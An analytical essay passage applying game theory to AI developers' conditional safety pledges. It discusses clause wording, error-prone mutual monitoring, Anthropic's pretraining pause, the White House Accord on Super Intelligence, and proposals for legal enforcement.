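Suppose two developers can each hold back or race, with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma in the first section. If each is bound by its pledge to match the other, they can keep their pledges by both holding back or both racing, but if nothing enforces the pledges, only mutual racing is stable.

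Developers might, however, prefer shared restraint to winning a dangerous race. If racing alone is worth 1 instead of 3, shared restraint is stable even without enforcement. Holding back is worth 2 if the rival also holds back and −1 if the rival races, so a developer that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 3p − 1 from holding back and p from racing. It therefore holds back if p is above one half. An announcement can help in this case, because a developer that plans to hold back wants its rival to know. If racing alone is worth 3, announcing restraint achieves as little as a driver's announcement in Chicken.

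The wording of a clause affects which outcome developers reach. If developers each promise, "We will keep this safeguard unless rivals abandon theirs," they start with the safeguard in place and keep it until one of them drops it. If the clause is instead "We will adopt this safeguard once rivals do," they start without it and could wait for each other indefinitely. The earlier version of Anthropic's policy was closer to the first wording for the measures it has since made recommendations for the industry. The new version may describe more accurately what Anthropic would have done anyway, but it leaves open which developer should act first.

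A clause that keeps safeguards in place until a rival drops its own is vulnerable to mistakes. Suppose two developers review each other every three months, and at each review each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the other has dropped its safeguards. If they never restore a dropped safeguard, the chance that both still have theirs after two years is only about 44%. Giving the rival time to answer an accusation, and restoring the safeguard if the accusation proves wrong, would make the arrangement much more durable.

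A developer can also break a deadlock by acting first, as grounded FairBot does when it occasionally cooperates without waiting for its opponent. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress on security by January. The length of the pause therefore depends on Anthropic's own progress rather than on a rival's behaviour. Smaller-scale research continues and will recover part of the lost time.

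OpenAI may have prompted other companies to publish perplexity figures. It published first, even though Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Microsoft followed, and Anthropic published twelve days after OpenAI, with Kaplan writing that he was "responding in kind". But outside researchers and commentators had also publicly urged other companies to publish, so the sequence alone does not show how much each company was responding to its rivals. A company also gives up far less by publishing a figure than by stopping at a limit.

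### What holds companies to their word

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mint reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it is not legally enforceable. The pact relies mainly on the industry to regulate itself and sets up four layers of oversight for advanced AI. According to Altman, the companies also agreed to establish safety standards and best practices.

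Because the companies signed together, none had to wait for another to go first. But before making its own safeguards depend on a rival's, a company would need to know whether the rival was keeping its promises. Outside audits could show this if the auditors all applied similar standards and shared some of their findings outside the company they inspected.

In Schelling's analysis, the fine for breaking a commitment has to exceed what a company would gain by breaking it. A moral obligation carries no such fine. Amodei has concluded that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. According to UA.News, he wants federal legislation requiring companies to assess risks before training a model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and the regulator could ban the release of any model that was too dangerous.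 Independent assessors would have the same access inside the company as its employees. Such a law would apply to every developer under US jurisdiction, so none of them would have to rely on a rival's goodwill, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

Reputation provides some enforcement. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this effect but points out that candidates may praise a practice because they want the job, which would mislead the other company about its importance. He also objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as copy its safety practices.

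Companies' legal documents may be a better guide than their essays to what they have promised. thezvi quotes the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale as stating that its call to pace AI development "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A rival that read the call as a commitment would have been mistaken. The later delay is stronger evidence, because Anthropic loses time by it, but it covers only one model.

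### Should safeguards depend on rivals?

The case for such clauses is that a developer that holds back alone can lose customers and influence over the industry while the public remains exposed to the same danger from someone else. An unconditional promise to hold back may also not be credible, since everyone can see how strong the pressure to abandon it would become. A conditional promise commits the developer to less and, if rivals believe it, gives them a reason to hold back too, which an unconditional promise to cooperate does not do in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

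The argument against safety clauses that respond to rivals is that the least careful company can set the standard for the rest. If one developer drops a safeguard, a second can cite the first to justify doing the same, and a third can cite both. A developer that wants to release a model can also choose the most alarming interpretation of a rival's actions, and outsiders will seldom have the evidence to contradict it. Pricing software reacts to a number that anyone can check, whereas a safety clause usually depends on the company's own judgement of what is happening inside another company.

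The strength of these objections depends on the safeguard. Measures that prevent a model from being stolen, or that make it refuse to help with weapons, reduce some of the danger even if nobody else adopts them, so a rival's carelessness is a weak reason to drop them. But a pause in development loses much of its benefit if competitors move ahead. Anthropic's division between safeguards it keeps whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry partly matches this difference.

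Where a condition is justified, its terms can limit the damage. A company could commit to publishing its evidence before relaxing a safeguard, letting an outside auditor check that evidence, and restoring the safeguard if the rival corrects its behaviour. It could also set minimum safeguards that it will keep whatever others do. A rival reading the policy would then know what to expect if it dropped its own safeguards, and the company would find it harder to use the rival as an excuse.
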